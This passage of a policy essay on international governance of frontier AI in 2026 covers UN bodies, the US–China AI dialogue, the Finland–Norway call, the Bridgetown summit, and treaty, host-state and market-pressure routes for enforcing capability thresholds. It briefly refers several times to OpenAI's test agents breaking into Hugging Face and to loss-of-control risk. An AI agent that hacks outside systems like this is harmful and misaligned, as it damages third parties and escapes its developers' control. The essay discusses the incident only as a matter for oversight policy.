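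The proposals concerned AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, so respondents were not thinking about extinction. Warfare is the closest of the three to extinction because its dangers cross borders, and it was also where respondents most favoured international regulation. They might favour it even more for extinction, but the experiment did not test this. The experiment also took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Respondents who chose "international" regulation were choosing cooperation in general, which does not show that they would let a global assembly overrule their government.

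### The institutions in late 2026

No existing global institution can order an AI company to stop. The UN's two AI bodies inform governments but do not bind them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from all regions, assesses evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together and first met in Geneva in July 2026. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, Guterres said 111 of the countries taking part had never joined a discussion on AI.

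In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on a specific subject, the attack on Hugging Face. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) raises the possibility that AI safety now concerns "collective security", and not only how companies govern themselves. The phrase has legal significance because the UN may not interfere in a state's domestic affairs unless the Security Council finds a threat to international peace, in which case it can order states to act. But the United States and China are permanent members, and each can veto such an order.

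The United States has opposed even the weaker institutions. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his country totally rejected efforts by international bodies to establish centralised control and global governance of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

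The American government has preferred agreements with companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's preferred name for AI). According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Brussels Times article *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

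Trump has also been willing to deal with China directly. After he met President Xi Jinping in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They could not agree on a name for the dialogue, which the White House calls "Super Intelligence" and China calls "AI" in the statements quoted by ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the American aims include sharing best practices for testing advanced models, which could one day help the two countries compare thresholds.

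For now, the incident channel is much more limited. VOA quotes Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, as saying that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. An incident that serious would require a notification but would not require anyone to halt work.

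The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States again restricted China's access to advanced chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi also called for AI to remain under human control. Neither account mentions a limit on how capable a model may become.

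Other governments have proposed going further. In September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for an international institution that could set standards, help verify them and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). This is the closest governments have come to proposing a global response to a threshold. But the call does not specify any thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed.

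Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown three days later. Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had said beforehand that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation", according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing.

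Mottley used the summit to claim sovereignty for the countries that buy AI. She argued that a laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to switch off any system it buys. That switch would protect Barbados from systems it had bought, but not from an agent running on somebody else's computers. Her demand for payment is closer to the Trail Smelter case, and it covers harm from agents that Barbados cannot switch off.

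### Three routes to legal or practical force

If a global assembly recommended a threshold, the recommendation could gain force in several ways.

| Route | Who has the final decision | Who must obey | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption by the host states | American and Chinese authorities | Companies in those countries | Either state can refuse, or repeal the rule later |
| A treaty | The governments that join, or a body they create | Member states, which then regulate their companies | The host states can stay out |
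| Pressure without legal force | Companies, after weighing the cost of refusing | Nobody | Companies can accept the cost |

If the host states adopt the assembly's threshold themselves, their sovereignty is fully respected. Congress could write the threshold into American law, or require a regulator to publish its reasons if it rejects the threshold, as public bodies in Wales must when they reject their commissioner's advice. Americans could still vote out the legislators responsible. But each government may wait for the other to act, since stopping alone would gain so little time.

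A treaty could bind both, but only if both joined. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has been in force since 2021. In the United States, a treaty also needs the support of two thirds of the senators who vote. The 34 senators from the 17 least populous states could block one, although they represent about 7% of Americans and 0.3% of the world's people.

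Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty of this kind, designed to prevent superintelligence until it can be developed safely. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the EU's AI Act. Smaller runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. By the estimates they use, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would prohibit training another model on that scale. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

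An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and its first members would be the United States and China. Other states with significant power over AI might join the council later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. They expect nearly all other countries to join the agreement, some for the benefits and others under the threat of sanctions.

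The governments of two countries with about 21% of the world's people would therefore decide how much computing power everyone else could use. One of the two does not hold competitive national elections. Neither the council nor the technical body represents the public, although Scher and colleagues cite the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for "strong public buy-in". They acknowledge that this distribution of power reflects "underlying geopolitical realities". In 2005, Nagel similarly argued that global justice would probably begin with unjust institutions that suited the most powerful states, and that people would then fight to make them fairer.

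A small change would give other people some protection. The United States and China could tighten a threshold by themselves, but a wider group of states and a representative assembly would both have to agree to loosen it. The council could still react to a new danger within days. Loosening a threshold would take longer, but the extra time is worth it because loosening is more likely than tightening to do irreversible harm.

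An assembly could apply pressure without legal force, and for that it would not need the approval of the Senate or the Communist Party. It could publish its judgement and hope to persuade customers, investors and employees. Governments elsewhere could go further by restricting access to their markets. dpa-AFX reports that President Emmanuel Macron of France wants to make market access conditional on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed. This is compatible with sovereignty in the narrow sense, because every state may decide what to allow on its own market. But Buchanan and Keohane count penalising disobedience as a form of ruling, so a group of states that shut out a company for ignoring an assembly would have to show that the assembly deserved to be obeyed.

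Controlling market access also works best for regulating products that are already on sale. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face and had not put them on sale anywhere. To prevent a similar incident, France would have to refuse a company's existing products because of how it trained and tested its next ones, and it would need inspectors inside a foreign laboratory to learn about that training and testing.
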